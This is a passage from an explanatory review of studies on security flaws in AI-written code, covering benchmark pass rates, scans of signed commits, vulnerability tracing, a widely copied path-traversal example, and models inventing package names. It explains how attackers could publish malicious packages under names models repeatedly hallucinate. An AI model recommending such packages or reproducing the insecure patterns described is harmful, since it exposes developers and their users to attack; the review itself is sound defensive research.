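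That matters because Veracode blames the low pass rates for cross-site scripting and log injection on "an architectural limitation". It argues that avoiding these flaws requires following a user's text through the whole program, whereas a safe database query looks the same everywhere. The distinction is reasonable, but the limit isn't fixed if a model can pass nearly half of the hard tasks. The test also makes these flaws especially hard to avoid, because the model is given only one function and the testers deliberately limited the variable names that would reveal whether the text came from a user. A human programmer given only that function wouldn't know where the text came from, though a careful one might neutralise it anyway.

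Other differences between models are small. In the July report, models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 53%, and the smallest averaged 51%. Models built for coding did no better than general ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, averaged 56%, compared with 51% for other models.

Veracode ran these tests itself and judged the results with its own product. Its July press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), recommends buying another Veracode product to deal with the problem. The company benefits when the failure rate sounds alarming, but it chose flaws that have an obvious safe alternative, which makes the test easier to check.

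### Tests that also check whether the code works

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, published a test that used the stricter measure. Kabanov gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash 200 tasks from two public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 83% to 95% of the answers worked, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation of models. Only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was meant to invite. On one benchmark, the model that wrote the most correct code came last for security.

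Checkmarx, which also sells security tools, initiated and paid for the study. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* says Kabanov's organisation had full control over the design and conclusions. It also describes the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code rather than of all answers. If that is right, the share of all answers that both worked and were secure would be lower, about 20% to 34%.

Both companies tested GPT-5.5, which scored 68% in Veracode's test and no more than 36% in Kabanov's. Kabanov's stricter measure, which also requires the code to work, explains only part of the gap. At most 17% of the answers in Kabanov's test failed to work, so GPT-5.5 would have scored at most 53% even if every broken answer had counted as secure. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the tasks or the judging.

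One of Kabanov's benchmarks, CyberSecEval, checks short snippets of code. In the other, SusVibes, a model has to make a change to a real project, which is closer to what coding agents do at work. Its 200 tasks come from 108 open-source Python projects, and each task is built around a vulnerability from the project's history.

Zhao and colleagues developed the SusVibes benchmark at Carnegie Mellon University and presented their results at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The agent that wrote the most working code solved 57% of the tasks but solved only 11.8% securely, so about 79% of its working code was insecure. Across 12 combinations of agents and settings, an average of less than 10% of solutions both worked and were secure. Endor Labs, a security company, ran the benchmark on the agents it considered best. Its *Is AI Coding Safe* reports that about 83% of the code they generated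 contained vulnerabilities.

### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow on the same questions

A high rate of flawed code doesn't show that assistants are worse than what programmers used before. *Just another copy and paste* (Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams, 2024) is one of the few studies to compare the two directly. The researchers took security-related Java questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2008 and 2017. They gave the full text of each question to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and asked for code that would compile. They then ran CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, on 108 pairs of snippets, each with one from Stack Overflow and one from ChatGPT.

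| | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets with at least one weakness | 87 | 83 |
| All weaknesses | 248 | 302 |
| Distinct weaknesses, counting repeats in a snippet once | 158 | 183 |
| Types of weakness (CWEs) | 19 | 22 |

ChatGPT's code had 18% fewer weaknesses in total than Stack Overflow's (the paper rounds this to 20%), a statistically significant difference. But slightly more of ChatGPT's snippets had at least one weakness, and when Hamer and colleagues compared the snippets pair by pair, the difference in the number of weaknesses was not significant. The pairwise test is more convincing because a few very bad snippets can inflate a total. The worst snippet, from Stack Overflow, had 24 weaknesses. The two sources were probably about equally insecure.

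However, only 67 of the 274 distinct weaknesses, about 25%, appeared in both the forum's snippet and ChatGPT's answer to the same question. Outdated encryption and hashing were the most common problems in both, with 95 cases from ChatGPT and 122 from the forum. ChatGPT wrote passwords or keys directly into the code more often (36 cases against 20), and eight of its snippets, but none of the forum's, had a loop that might never end. But it never mishandled the starting value of a random number generator, a mistake that appeared 16 times in the forum's code.

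ChatGPT and the forum tended to give insecure code for the same questions, but most of the weaknesses in ChatGPT's code were not in the forum's answers. So ChatGPT wasn't simply repeating those answers.

The comparison applies narrowly. The researchers started with 3,739 snippets from the forum but could use only a small fraction, because most wouldn't compile. They deliberately chose questions about security, and they describe the result as an upper bound for the forum. CodeQL also flagged code-quality problems, such as lines that can never run, so not all of the 550 findings would be useful to an attacker. The comparison also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than any leading model of 2026.

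### Why models write insecure code

The most common explanation is that models learned from insecure code. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) argues that models generate the patterns they have seen most often, and that public repositories are full of old, unsafe ones. It suggests that Java has the lowest score of the four languages, at 29%, because so much public Java code predates modern security practice. Veracode didn't test this explanation, and one of its own results can't be explained by frequency alone. Models choose safe database queries in 82% of tasks, even though Veracode says they see far more unsafe ones during training. The many articles and code reviews that warn against this mistake may also influence them.

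Better evidence comes from changing what a model learns. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues gave five models ten partly written programs to complete in four languages. To make the output safer, they tried three ways of rewording the request, and they also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, in this case on secure examples. They found that fine-tuning worked best, with an average advantage of about 80% over the best prompting method. This shows that training examples affect how secure a model's code is, but not that old public code caused the vulnerabilities in the first place.

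Asking for secure code helped only a little in the recent tests, which suggests that the lack of such a request is not the main cause of vulnerable code. In Kabanov's study, an instruction to follow security best practice added between 1 and 8 percentage points on the tasks set in real projects, Lagonsin reports. Zhao and colleagues told agents which type of weakness to avoid, but security improved by only about 3 points, and the share of working solutions fell by as much as 7 points.

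Kabanov found that models could often name the right defence when asked about it directly. In several cases a model described the exact protection it needed in its planning notes, then wrote the vulnerable version anyway. So missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. More structured help had a larger effect:

- Telling the model to reason harder didn't improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions.
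- When the model first had to write a threat model, a list of the ways an attacker might misuse the code, 43% to 49% of its answers worked and were secure.
- Adding a separate security review afterwards raised this to between 47% and 56%, at four to five times the computing cost of generating the code alone.

How much a request helps also depends on the flaw. All four methods that Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tried could remove SQL injection completely, because a standard fix exists. They worked less well on checks of user input, where the right rule differs from program to program. Some fixes introduced new weaknesses, often in the code meant to check the input.

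The third proposed cause, which has the least direct evidence of the three, is how companies train models to code. Veracode argues that training mostly rewards code that compiles and passes tests, and that insecure code usually does both. Kabanov's results fit this, since the share of working code has risen much faster than security, but they would fit equally well if security were simply harder to learn. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with security checks among the rewards and once without. Neither company's test did this, and the fine-tuning experiment changed the examples rather than the rewards.

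### Why these are not rates for code in use

Every task in the test can be done in a safe or an unsafe way, so a 62% pass rate doesn't mean that 38% of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Much ordinary code, such as a function that formats a date or moves a button, involves no such choice. Suppose that 5% of the functions in a project do involve such a choice, and that the model gets 38% of them wrong. Then about 2% of the project's functions would have one of these flaws. The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure, which must vary a lot between a banking website and a video game.

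The error could also go the other way. Veracode looks for only four flaws, so code that passes may have others. It also tests models without the tools, surrounding files and human review they would normally have. An agent working in a real project can see how the existing code queries the database and will probably do it the same way, whether or not that way is safe. A test of the model alone can't show how many of its flawed suggestions programmers would reject or repair.

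Most of these tests also lack a human control group. Veracode didn't ask any programmers to complete its 80 functions under the same conditions. SusVibes has a partial human comparison, because people wrote the original vulnerabilities. But it includes only tasks that people got wrong, so it would be unfair to use their record to judge an agent's 11.8% as either good or bad. In Acar's experiment, 51% of the working solutions from people who could use only Stack Overflow were secure. That is close to the averages in Veracode's first reports, but the tasks and scoring were different, so the similarity may well be a coincidence.

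## Vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code in real repositories

Researchers search public repositories for AI-written code to find out how often flaws reach code that people keep. They can identify AI-written code only where a tool signed the commit or somebody credited the tool in a comment. Some researchers scan this labelled code for weaknesses, while others start from a published vulnerability and trace it back to the commit that caused it.

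### Scanning each commit before and after

Liu and colleagues searched GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026 for commits with an AI tool's signature. They kept only projects that at least 100 users had starred, or bookmarked. This left 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories, about 85% of them by Copilot or Claude and the rest by Cursor, Gemini and Devin. The study covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code, excluding test files.

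To separate the assistants' mistakes from older ones, the researchers scanned each changed file as it stood just before the commit and again just after. If a file already has a warning on line 40 and the assistant adds two lines at the top, the same warning appears on line 42 in the second scan, so the program pairs the two and ignores them. A warning counts as introduced if it appears only in the second scan, on a line that the commit changed, and as fixed if it appears only in the first.

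Most of the 484,366 issues they found were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain without breaking it.

| Type of issue | Issues introduced | Share of all issues | Commits that introduced at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 (8.5%) |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 (0.5%) |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 (1.7%) |
| All types | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 (9.1%) |

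About one commit in 59 introduced a security issue, and these commits introduced more than four issues each on average. The commits were spread over 1,643 repositories, about a quarter of the total. The most common security warning, with 8,677 cases, was for possible path traversal, the flaw in the invoice function. In one of Microsoft's own projects, Copilot wrote a database query that included a table name supplied by the user, which made SQL injection possible. The maintainer removed the query after several weeks.

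*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found a similarly low rate in agents' "silent" pull requests, which nobody discussed. In 98.53% of them, the number of vulnerabilities in the project didn't change. A pull request that removed one flaw and added another would also count as no change. Most agents in the study often introduced and fixed the same type of flaw.

### False alarms and the missing comparison

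Two members of Liu's team checked 99 of the reported issues by hand and judged 85.9% of them to be real. At that rate, about 19,500 of the 22,687 security issues would be real, but the rate for security issues may differ. They make up less than 5% of all the issues, so a random sample of 99 would contain only about five, too few to estimate a separate rate. The team also counted an unsafe pattern as real whether or not an attacker could exploit it, so it is unknown how many of the 22,687 weaknesses are vulnerabilities.

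The same check gives the method a recall (the share of real flaws it finds) of 100%, but only because every issue in the sample was one the tools had flagged. The check therefore can't measure how many flaws the scanners missed.

The assistants fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed. A growing project tends to gain issues whoever writes the code, so this ratio doesn't by itself show that the code was deteriorating. The researchers also left out commits that only deleted code, so they may have missed flaws that were fixed by deletion.

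The 1.5% and 1.7% figures are hard to judge without the same figures for people working on similar projects. Liu and colleagues decided against such a comparison because many commits without an AI signature also contain AI-written code. That is a fair reason, but without the comparison their study can't show whether the assistants did better or worse than people would have.

### How long the issues stay

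The researchers then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. This rate covers all types of issue, most of them code smells, so the rate for vulnerabilities alone may differ.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
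| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues that remain is about the same for those under three months old as for those over nine months old. If developers fixed issues at a steady pace, far fewer of the oldest ones would remain. Most issues may disappear within weeks while the rest stay indefinitely, although the older commits also came from earlier tools and perhaps different kinds of project. In one case, a maintainer removed an unused variable the next day. In another, Devin wrote a network request in December 2024 with no time limit, so it could wait forever for a reply, and the request was still there when the researchers checked.

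An issue also counts as gone if someone deletes or completely rewrites the file, even if nobody noticed the problem. Liu and colleagues say that their 22.7% rate may therefore slightly underestimate how long issues last, but their own check suggests that it could be much too low. The accuracy figures they report imply that 48 of the 99 issues checked by hand were still present, about twice the overall share. The sample came only from commits they had already verified, so it may have included few of the very large commits that can add hundreds of issues at once, but the 22.7% rate is uncertain either way.

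### Files that credit an AI tool

An earlier study, *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025), used comments instead of signatures to find AI-written code. In February 2024, the researchers searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot". They got 82,413 results, but most were duplicates or text documents. They eventually analysed 7,703 files with CodeQL and found no catalogued weakness (CWE) in 87.9% of them.

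The other 12.1% of files can't be compared directly with the 1.7% of commits in Liu's study, because a file usually contains more code than a single commit. Schreiber and Tippe also ran CodeQL's checks for code quality, so the 12.1% overstates the share of files with a security problem.

CodeQL found a weakness in 16% to 19% of the Python files, about 9% of the JavaScript files and 3% to 7% of the TypeScript files, depending on the AI tool. More than 90% of the files credited ChatGPT, in the versions available by early 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. It also covers only people who credited the tool, who may be more careful than those who didn't.

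### Comparisons with human-written code

Two studies from 2026 compare AI-written code with human code directly, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, also searched for comments that credit an AI tool, this time up to the end of 2025. They identified the function or file each comment referred to, then looked for comparable human-written code in the same language and repository. They searched the same folder first, then nearby ones, and preferred code whose length was within 20% of the AI code's. To avoid unlabelled AI code, they took the human code from before the project's first known AI commit, when the project had stopped growing quickly. They matched 36,855 AI-written functions and similar units with 65,391 human-written ones, and 7,471 AI-written files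 with 15,424 human-written files.

CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human-written code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.514 and 0.52. The AI-written code also contained fewer passwords and keys.

Most of the difference in total alerts has little to do with security. Unused variables and code that can never run accounted for 51.0% of the human code's alerts and 44.6% of the AI code's. Excluding them leaves roughly 6.6 alerts per 1,000 lines of human code and 5.6 per 1,000 lines of AI code, which removes about two-thirds of the gap. The rates of high-risk alerts are more relevant here, and they show no advantage for either. Log injection, which models rarely avoided in Veracode's tests, was among the AI code's most common weaknesses but not the human code's.

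In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared human and AI functions meant to do the same thing. They took human-written functions from more than 34,000 repositories and gave models only the docstring, the short description that programmers put at the top of a function. The models wrote their own versions, which produced 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C. Nobody had chosen to keep the AI versions or fitted them into a project.

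The two studies disagree about serious flaws in all three of the languages they share:

| Language | Mao: high-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | Improta: security findings in paired functions |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Fewer in AI code | More in AI code, and more severe |
| Java | Fewer in AI code | More in AI code, and more severe |
| C | More in AI code | Fewer high-severity memory flaws in AI code |

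One possible explanation is that people reject or repair the worst suggestions before committing them. That would fit the Python and Java results but not the C results, where the code people kept looked worse than the models' unedited output. The studies also used different scanners and models. Improta and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT models and two smaller families of coding models, while most of the code in Mao's study came from ChatGPT and similar general-purpose tools. The AI functions in Improta's study were about half as long as the human ones, so whether AI or human code looks better could depend on whether the count is per function or per line.

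Mao's comparison is more relevant to what ends up in real projects because people had accepted the code. But people may give assistants different work from what they do themselves. If a programmer asks ChatGPT for a function that formats dates but writes the login page by hand, matching the two by length and folder won't make the comparison fair. The human code was also older. The study is reasonable evidence that the AI-written code people kept and labelled was not much worse than their own, but not that an assistant would have been equally safe on the same tasks.

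Later repairs might reveal flaws that a scanner misses. Mao and colleagues found little difference in the first week after a commit, but within 90 days AI-written code had received more edits and slightly more fixes. A small part of the code accounted for most of the extra edits and fixes.

Khosravani and Mockus seem to have found the opposite. They expected that if Claude Code wrote 30% of a project's commits, 30% of the bug fixes by people would come right after one of its commits to the same file. The actual share was only a third of the expected share. People also undid Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. The researchers take the bug-fix results as evidence against the idea that AI commits systematically introduce more defects. However, they counted only bug fixes by people, and more than half of Claude Code's own commits mentioned fixing a bug, so it may have repaired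 many of its mistakes before a person had to. Neither result is specifically about security.

### Tracing a published vulnerability to its source

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts with vulnerabilities that someone has already reported. SSLab is a security research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and "vibe coding" means having AI write software without reading the code closely. According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the project works backwards from each advisory, a public notice of a vulnerability:

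1. The program looks for the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. It uses "git blame", a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the repaired lines came from.
3. It checks those earlier commits for the signatures of about 40 AI tools.
4. If it finds one, a language model studies the fix and judges whether the signed commit really caused the vulnerability.

By 24 March 2026, the Radar had processed 46,831 advisories and linked 78 of them to AI-written code. It rated 43 of those as critical or high severity. The group doesn't seem to have published a later count. Georgia Tech's 13 April article, *Bad Vibes*, gives a slightly older total of 74.

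Some of the mistakes are serious. In MyTube, a stranger could register a passkey (a replacement for a password) and become an administrator. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, put an identifier from an outside service directly into a file path, the same mistake as in the invoice function. Other cases matter less to most users, such as a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that an attacker could exploit only with physical access to the device.

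Only about 11,200 of the advisories (24%) had a fix that the program could use, and it couldn't trace the rest. The 78 cases are therefore about 0.7% of the advisories it could examine, compared with 0.17% of all advisories.

Even after a flaw is fixed, it can be hard to find the commit that caused it. A programmer could fix the invoice function by adding the missing check, without changing any line that git blame could trace. In other cases, the last person to change a line may only have reformatted it. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) calls such automatic tracing unreliable and says that AI agents have reduced the problem but not solved it.

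### Why the researchers call it a lower bound

On the project's GitHub page, Georgia Tech SSLab calls its numbers "a strict lower bound", mainly because the Radar can detect only commits with a signature. It also misses flaws that are unreported, in private code, or without a public fix.

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the Radar, gives the example of OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and, he says, relied heavily on vibe coding. The Radar could confirm only about 20 cases because OpenClaw's developers had removed most of the signatures. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao estimates that the true number of cases across open-source software is five to ten times the number detected, or roughly 400 to 700. His estimate is closer to an informed guess than a measurement because it relies on projects like OpenClaw,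 which may be unusual.

The count could also include mistakes, as the group itself warns. According to the GitHub page, the first automated screening is right about 80% of the time, and a second model then investigates the remaining cases in more depth. The group doesn't give an error rate for that last step. A signed commit can also include lines a person wrote. Missed cases probably outnumber false ones by a wide margin, but "strict" is too strong a word for the count.

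Zhao also argues that such a small count doesn't show that AI-written code is safe. Zhao points out in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If AI had caused only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would have to be "orders of magnitude safer" than human code, which Zhao doesn't find credible.

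Zhao's conclusion is sound, but Zhao exaggerates the gap between AI's share of vulnerabilities and its share of commits. Among the advisories that the program could trace, AI accounts for about 0.7% of vulnerabilities. It accounts for at least 4% of commits, about six times as much. Much of that difference could be due to timing. People often find vulnerabilities years after the code was written, and assistants wrote very little code a few years ago. One would therefore expect AI's share of vulnerabilities to be low in early 2026 even if AI-written code were exactly as flawed as other code.

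### Tools that sign their work

Of the 35 cases the Radar had found for March, 27 involved Claude Code, four Copilot, two Devin, one Cursor, and one a tool called Aether. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code appears most often mainly because it "always leaves a signature". Copilot's suggestions inside an editor don't leave one.

Suppose two tools each cause 100 vulnerabilities that people later report and fix. One signs 90% of its commits and the other signs 5%. The Radar could find up to 90 cases for the first tool and only five for the second, although they did equal harm. Ranking tools by number of cases therefore makes the tool from the more open company look worse, and a developer could improve a tool's position by turning the signature off.

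It would be fairer to divide by the number of signed commits, as Liu and colleagues did for the issues their scanners found. Claude's commits introduced an average of 0.103 security issues each, compared with 0.045 for Copilot and 0.043 for Devin. But a commit can be a one-line correction or an entire feature, and the researchers say the differences may come from how people use each tool. The figures don't show that Claude writes less secure code than Copilot, because they don't compare issues per line of code on similar tasks.

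### The monthly rise

The Radar found about 18 cases in 2025, then six in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The March figure comes from a count on the 20th, so the month wasn't even over. It is tempting to conclude that AI-written code was becoming more dangerous, but the number of cases depends on several things at once:

cases found = AI-written code × vulnerabilities per line × share that people report and fix × share with a signature

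Only the second factor describes how secure the code is, and the other three were probably rising too.

The Radar's monthly count of vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code grew almost sixfold between January and March. The amount of AI-written code was certainly growing too, and according to Zhao in Infosecurity Magazine, Claude Code's share of public commits on GitHub was still climbing. Flaws are reported some time after they are written, but growth in use could account for some of the increase.

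The share with a signature may also have risen. Zhao told The Register that a year earlier most developers had used AI for autocomplete, but now they were having it write whole projects. If a developer switches from autocomplete to an agent that signs its commits and gets the same flaw from both, the Radar's count goes from zero to one even though the software is no less secure. Zhao thinks the change in use also makes the code riskier, because people now release code they have barely read. Zhao may be right, but the monthly count can't separate an increase in risk from an increase in signatures.

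Reporting is also uneven. OpenClaw accounts for about 20 of the 74 cases and five of the ten most recent on the dashboard in March. When many people start examining one popular project, the total can jump without any change elsewhere.

Some vulnerability reports are fake. JFrog, a software security company, found that AI had invented 54 of the 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). The fake CVEs still reached the US government's official database. The Radar should exclude most of them from its cases because it needs a real fix to trace, but they can inflate the number of advisories it compares those cases with.

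The rise does show that AI-written vulnerabilities were reaching published software and that maintainers had more of them to fix each month. To find out whether the code was getting worse, researchers would have to group the cases by commit date rather than report date. They would then divide each month's count by the amount of signed code from that month, and allow the same time for finding flaws in every month's code. With a one-year window, for example, they could not compare code from March 2025 and March 2026 until March 2027.

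## Whether the same flaw recurs across unrelated projects

Scanner totals don't show whether two projects have the same flaw. Liu and colleagues counted 8,677 warnings of possible path traversal in AI-written commits. These could be thousands of separate mistakes, or a few that models repeat in many projects. If models do repeat the same mistakes, an attacker who understood one flaw could use it against many projects.

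Unrelated projects may contain the same flawed code, which suggests that people copied it from one source. Or they may share only a type of flaw, such as a missing check on a path. A shared type is weak evidence of a common source, because programmers made the same types of mistake in unrelated projects long before AI assistants existed.

### A file server from 2010

The best-documented case is a short code example that people passed around for 15 years. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) traced its history and then searched GitHub for projects with the same flaw.

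The example is about a dozen lines of code for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, usually on a server. It sets up a small web server that sends visitors the files in one folder. Like the invoice function, it never checks that the requested path stays inside that folder. A path can include steps that go up to the parent folder, so a request with enough of them can reach any file the server program can read, including files that hold passwords or keys. Some versions also load the whole file into memory before sending it, so a request for a very large file can crash the server.

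The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found is a gist from 2010, a snippet on GitHub's service for sharing short pieces of code. It has 543 stars and 204 forks (other users' copies). A commenter warned in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another repeated the warning in 2014, but someone else tested the code and declared it safe. The argument started again in 2018, when one user insisted that the person raising the problem didn't understand it.

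By then the example had spread. It entered Mozilla's documentation for web developers in 2015, and nobody corrected it there until 2022. The vulnerable version reached Stack Overflow in late 2015, in an answer that people later edited several times without fixing the flaw. The same pattern appeared under another question in 2016, where a reader suspected a problem but couldn't confirm it. One of the two pages has more than 758,000 views and the other more than 88,000. Several Node.js courses also taught the code.

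Akhoundali and colleagues think developers judged the code safe because of how they tested it. A browser resolves any upward steps ("../") in an address before sending it, so a developer who typed in a malicious address sent the server a harmless one, and the server behaved correctly. A popular command-line tool for web requests does the same by default. Attackers can use software that sends the address unchanged.

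The researchers didn't interview the people who had called the code safe, but their explanation fits the comments under the gist. Some of these developers were more careful than the participants in Acar's experiment who pasted code they didn't understand. They heard a warning and checked it, but their test couldn't reveal the flaw. Akhoundali and colleagues argue that a working demonstration of the flaw would have settled the matter, but nobody had posted one.

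### Confirmed cases on GitHub

The researchers built a program to find affected projects. It searched GitHub, filtered the results with static analysis and tried to run each suspect file. If a file started a working server, the program placed a marker file outside the folder the server was meant to share and tried to fetch it. All of this took place in isolated containers on the researchers' own machine.

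| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects collected | 40,546 |
| Files in those projects | 41,870 |
| Files that static analysis flagged | 8,397 |
| Flagged files that ran automatically | 4,489 |
| Confirmed vulnerable | 1,756 |
| Projects fixed after a report | 63 |

Each of the 1,756 servers returned a file it should have protected, which confirms that these are vulnerabilities and not just scanner warnings. The same simple request worked against 1,749 of them. An attacker can therefore reuse one request against projects whose code differs, as long as they fail in the same way.

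The real number is probably higher. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, and the researchers could only partly get around this limit. They also started 30 popular programs by hand after the automatic method had failed, and nine of these were vulnerable. They didn't count forks, although the most popular project in their data had more than 5,200. But they give 1,756 as the number of both vulnerable files and vulnerable projects, and 36 projects had two vulnerable files each, so the number of separate projects they found may be closer to 1,720.

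The paper probably overstates how severe the flaws were. It reports a median CVSS score of 9.1, which is critical. But under its scoring method, a server that exposes files over a network gets 9.1 only if an attacker can also crash it. Otherwise, the CVSS formula gives 7.5. The researchers could crash only 484 servers, fewer than a third, so the median should be no higher than 7.5. A few maintainers also replied that they used the code only for development or testing, so some of the programs were never online.

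The researchers sent full details of the flaw to 464 projects, and 63 of them (14%) fixed it. They contacted the 31 most popular projects privately, and 13 of those fixed the flaw. Of the other 433, which received a pull request with a fix, 50 fixed it. Two maintainers took the report for spam. Most of the vulnerable projects received no report because the researchers left out those with very few stars or no recent activity. Fewer than 4% of the confirmed cases are known to have been fixed. One fix may prevent further copies because it corrected the material for a web development course at a leading US university.

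It is less certain that all 1,756 cases came from the same example, because the researchers searched for a pattern and confirmed matches by their behaviour, but didn't compare each file's text with the gist. Joining two paths is an obvious way to write a file server, so some programmers may have made the mistake on their own. The number of vulnerable files rose until 2017, soon after the code reached Mozilla and Stack Overflow, and rose again from 2019, when a popular free course came out. The timing is consistent with copying, but the number of Node.js projects was also growing, and Akhoundali and colleagues say they would need more evidence to blame the course. AI assistants can't explain either rise, because few people were using them yet.

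### Asking chatbots for the same server

Akhoundali and colleagues also asked chatbots to write a file server of this kind and then attacked the resulting servers. They made each request ten times per chatbot, for 80 runs in each condition.

| Request | Vulnerable servers out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write a file server, with no mention of security | 76 (95%) |
| Follow-up in the same conversation: make it secure | 42 (52.5%) |
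| Write a secure file server, in a new conversation | 56 (70%) |

A user who asked for a secure server from the start still got a vulnerable one most of the time. Asking afterwards worked better, and only one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot in its "creative" mode, did better when asked at the start. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It may be easier for a model to find a flaw in code already in the conversation than to guess which danger "secure" refers to.

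These percentages apply to a narrow test. The researchers told the chatbots not to use outside packages, which ruled out the easiest safe solution, a well-tested package that already includes the check. The 80 runs also came from only a few chatbots, so one chatbot's habit could account for ten results. GPT-3.5 and Copilot's "balanced" mode didn't produce a secure server in any condition.

The chatbots are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the test on current models. Veracode's regular tests don't cover path traversal. The 95% failure rate therefore applies to early chatbots, and it would be wrong to quote it for an assistant in late 2026.

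The researchers conclude that the vulnerable code had "poisoned" the models, which is plausible because the example was widespread on the public web, where model developers get training data. But the experiment tested whether the servers were vulnerable, not whether their code resembled the gist. A model could make this mistake for the same reason as a programmer who had never seen the example. Either way, if 76 users had accepted these servers, the flaw would have spread by regeneration.

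### Whether different models make the same mistakes

If every model tended to make the same mistakes, flaws would recur even among projects that used different assistants. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three Python scripts that an office worker might want: one to collect product prices from a website, one to email a list of people, and one to sort new files into folders. They ran each request once on each assistant, which produced nine scripts.

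They then had Claude Code review the scripts and merge its findings into 17 classes. Nine classes appeared in code from all three chatbots, and 14 in code from at least two. For example, all three file sorters took folder names from a settings file without checking where they led, another form of path traversal.

Kahn and Hastings also report that each chatbot's code had about the same number of vulnerability classes: 13 for ChatGPT, 14 for Copilot and 12 for Gemini. They take this as a sign that no chatbot was safer than the others. But their instructions limited the reviewer to five findings per script, and it returned exactly five every time, 45 in all, so each chatbot had 15 findings regardless of how good its code was. The totals are also inconsistent. Nine classes shared by all three chatbots, five shared by two and three found in only one would give chatbot counts that sum to 40, but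 13, 14 and 12 sum to 39.

The overlap between classes is more informative than the totals, but nobody checked the findings by hand. The list also includes items such as code that never runs, which is not really a vulnerability. The chatbots were asked to read folder names from a settings file, so part of the overlap came from the task, and three human programmers with the same instructions might well have left out the same check.

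A larger experiment supports the idea that models tend to repeat the same flaws. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write 1,050 programs. Most were web applications such as shops, blogs and dashboards. They scanned the code with two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, and linked each warning to a feature that users can see, such as logging in or uploading a file.

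The models often introduced the same type of flaw when they built the same feature. The researchers' score for this recurrence ranged from 31% for Grok to 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, and four of the six models scored 100% on account registration. Many flaws also recurred when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, though this varied more between models, from 12% for Grok to 36% for Composer.

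Some of these habits are specific to one model and others are common to several. For each model, Kordonsky and colleagues listed the flaws that tended to accompany each feature, then checked what share of the warnings in new applications the list covered. When they used another model's list instead, coverage with Semgrep fell by an average of 16.4 percentage points, to nearly three-quarters of the level reached with the model's own list. Most of what the lists captured was therefore not specific to one model.

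These are again scanner warnings. In a manual check of a sample, 82% of CodeQL's warnings and 74% of Semgrep's were genuine insecure patterns. The study also has no human-written applications for comparison, and human programmers have habits too. Kordonsky and colleagues point out that security testers already guess a website's likely flaws from the features it offers.

Both studies are evidence that the same types of flaw recur across AI-written projects. They didn't compare the text of the code, so they don't show whether models give different users the same flawed function.

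### Invented package names

Package names allow a stricter test because they can be compared exactly. Assistants sometimes tell a programmer to install a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails and the programmer looks for another. But on the main public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, anyone can publish under an unused name, and nobody reviews a first upload. Someone could publish malicious code under a name that a model repeatedly generates, and programmers who followed the model's advice would install it. Unrelated projects would then share the same malicious code.

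For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. About a fifth of the packages the models named didn't exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones, which anyone can download and run.

To test whether the invented names were random, the researchers took 500 requests that had produced one and repeated each request ten times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%, so only some of the inventions were random. The repetition was mostly within individual models, since 81% of the distinct names came from only one model.

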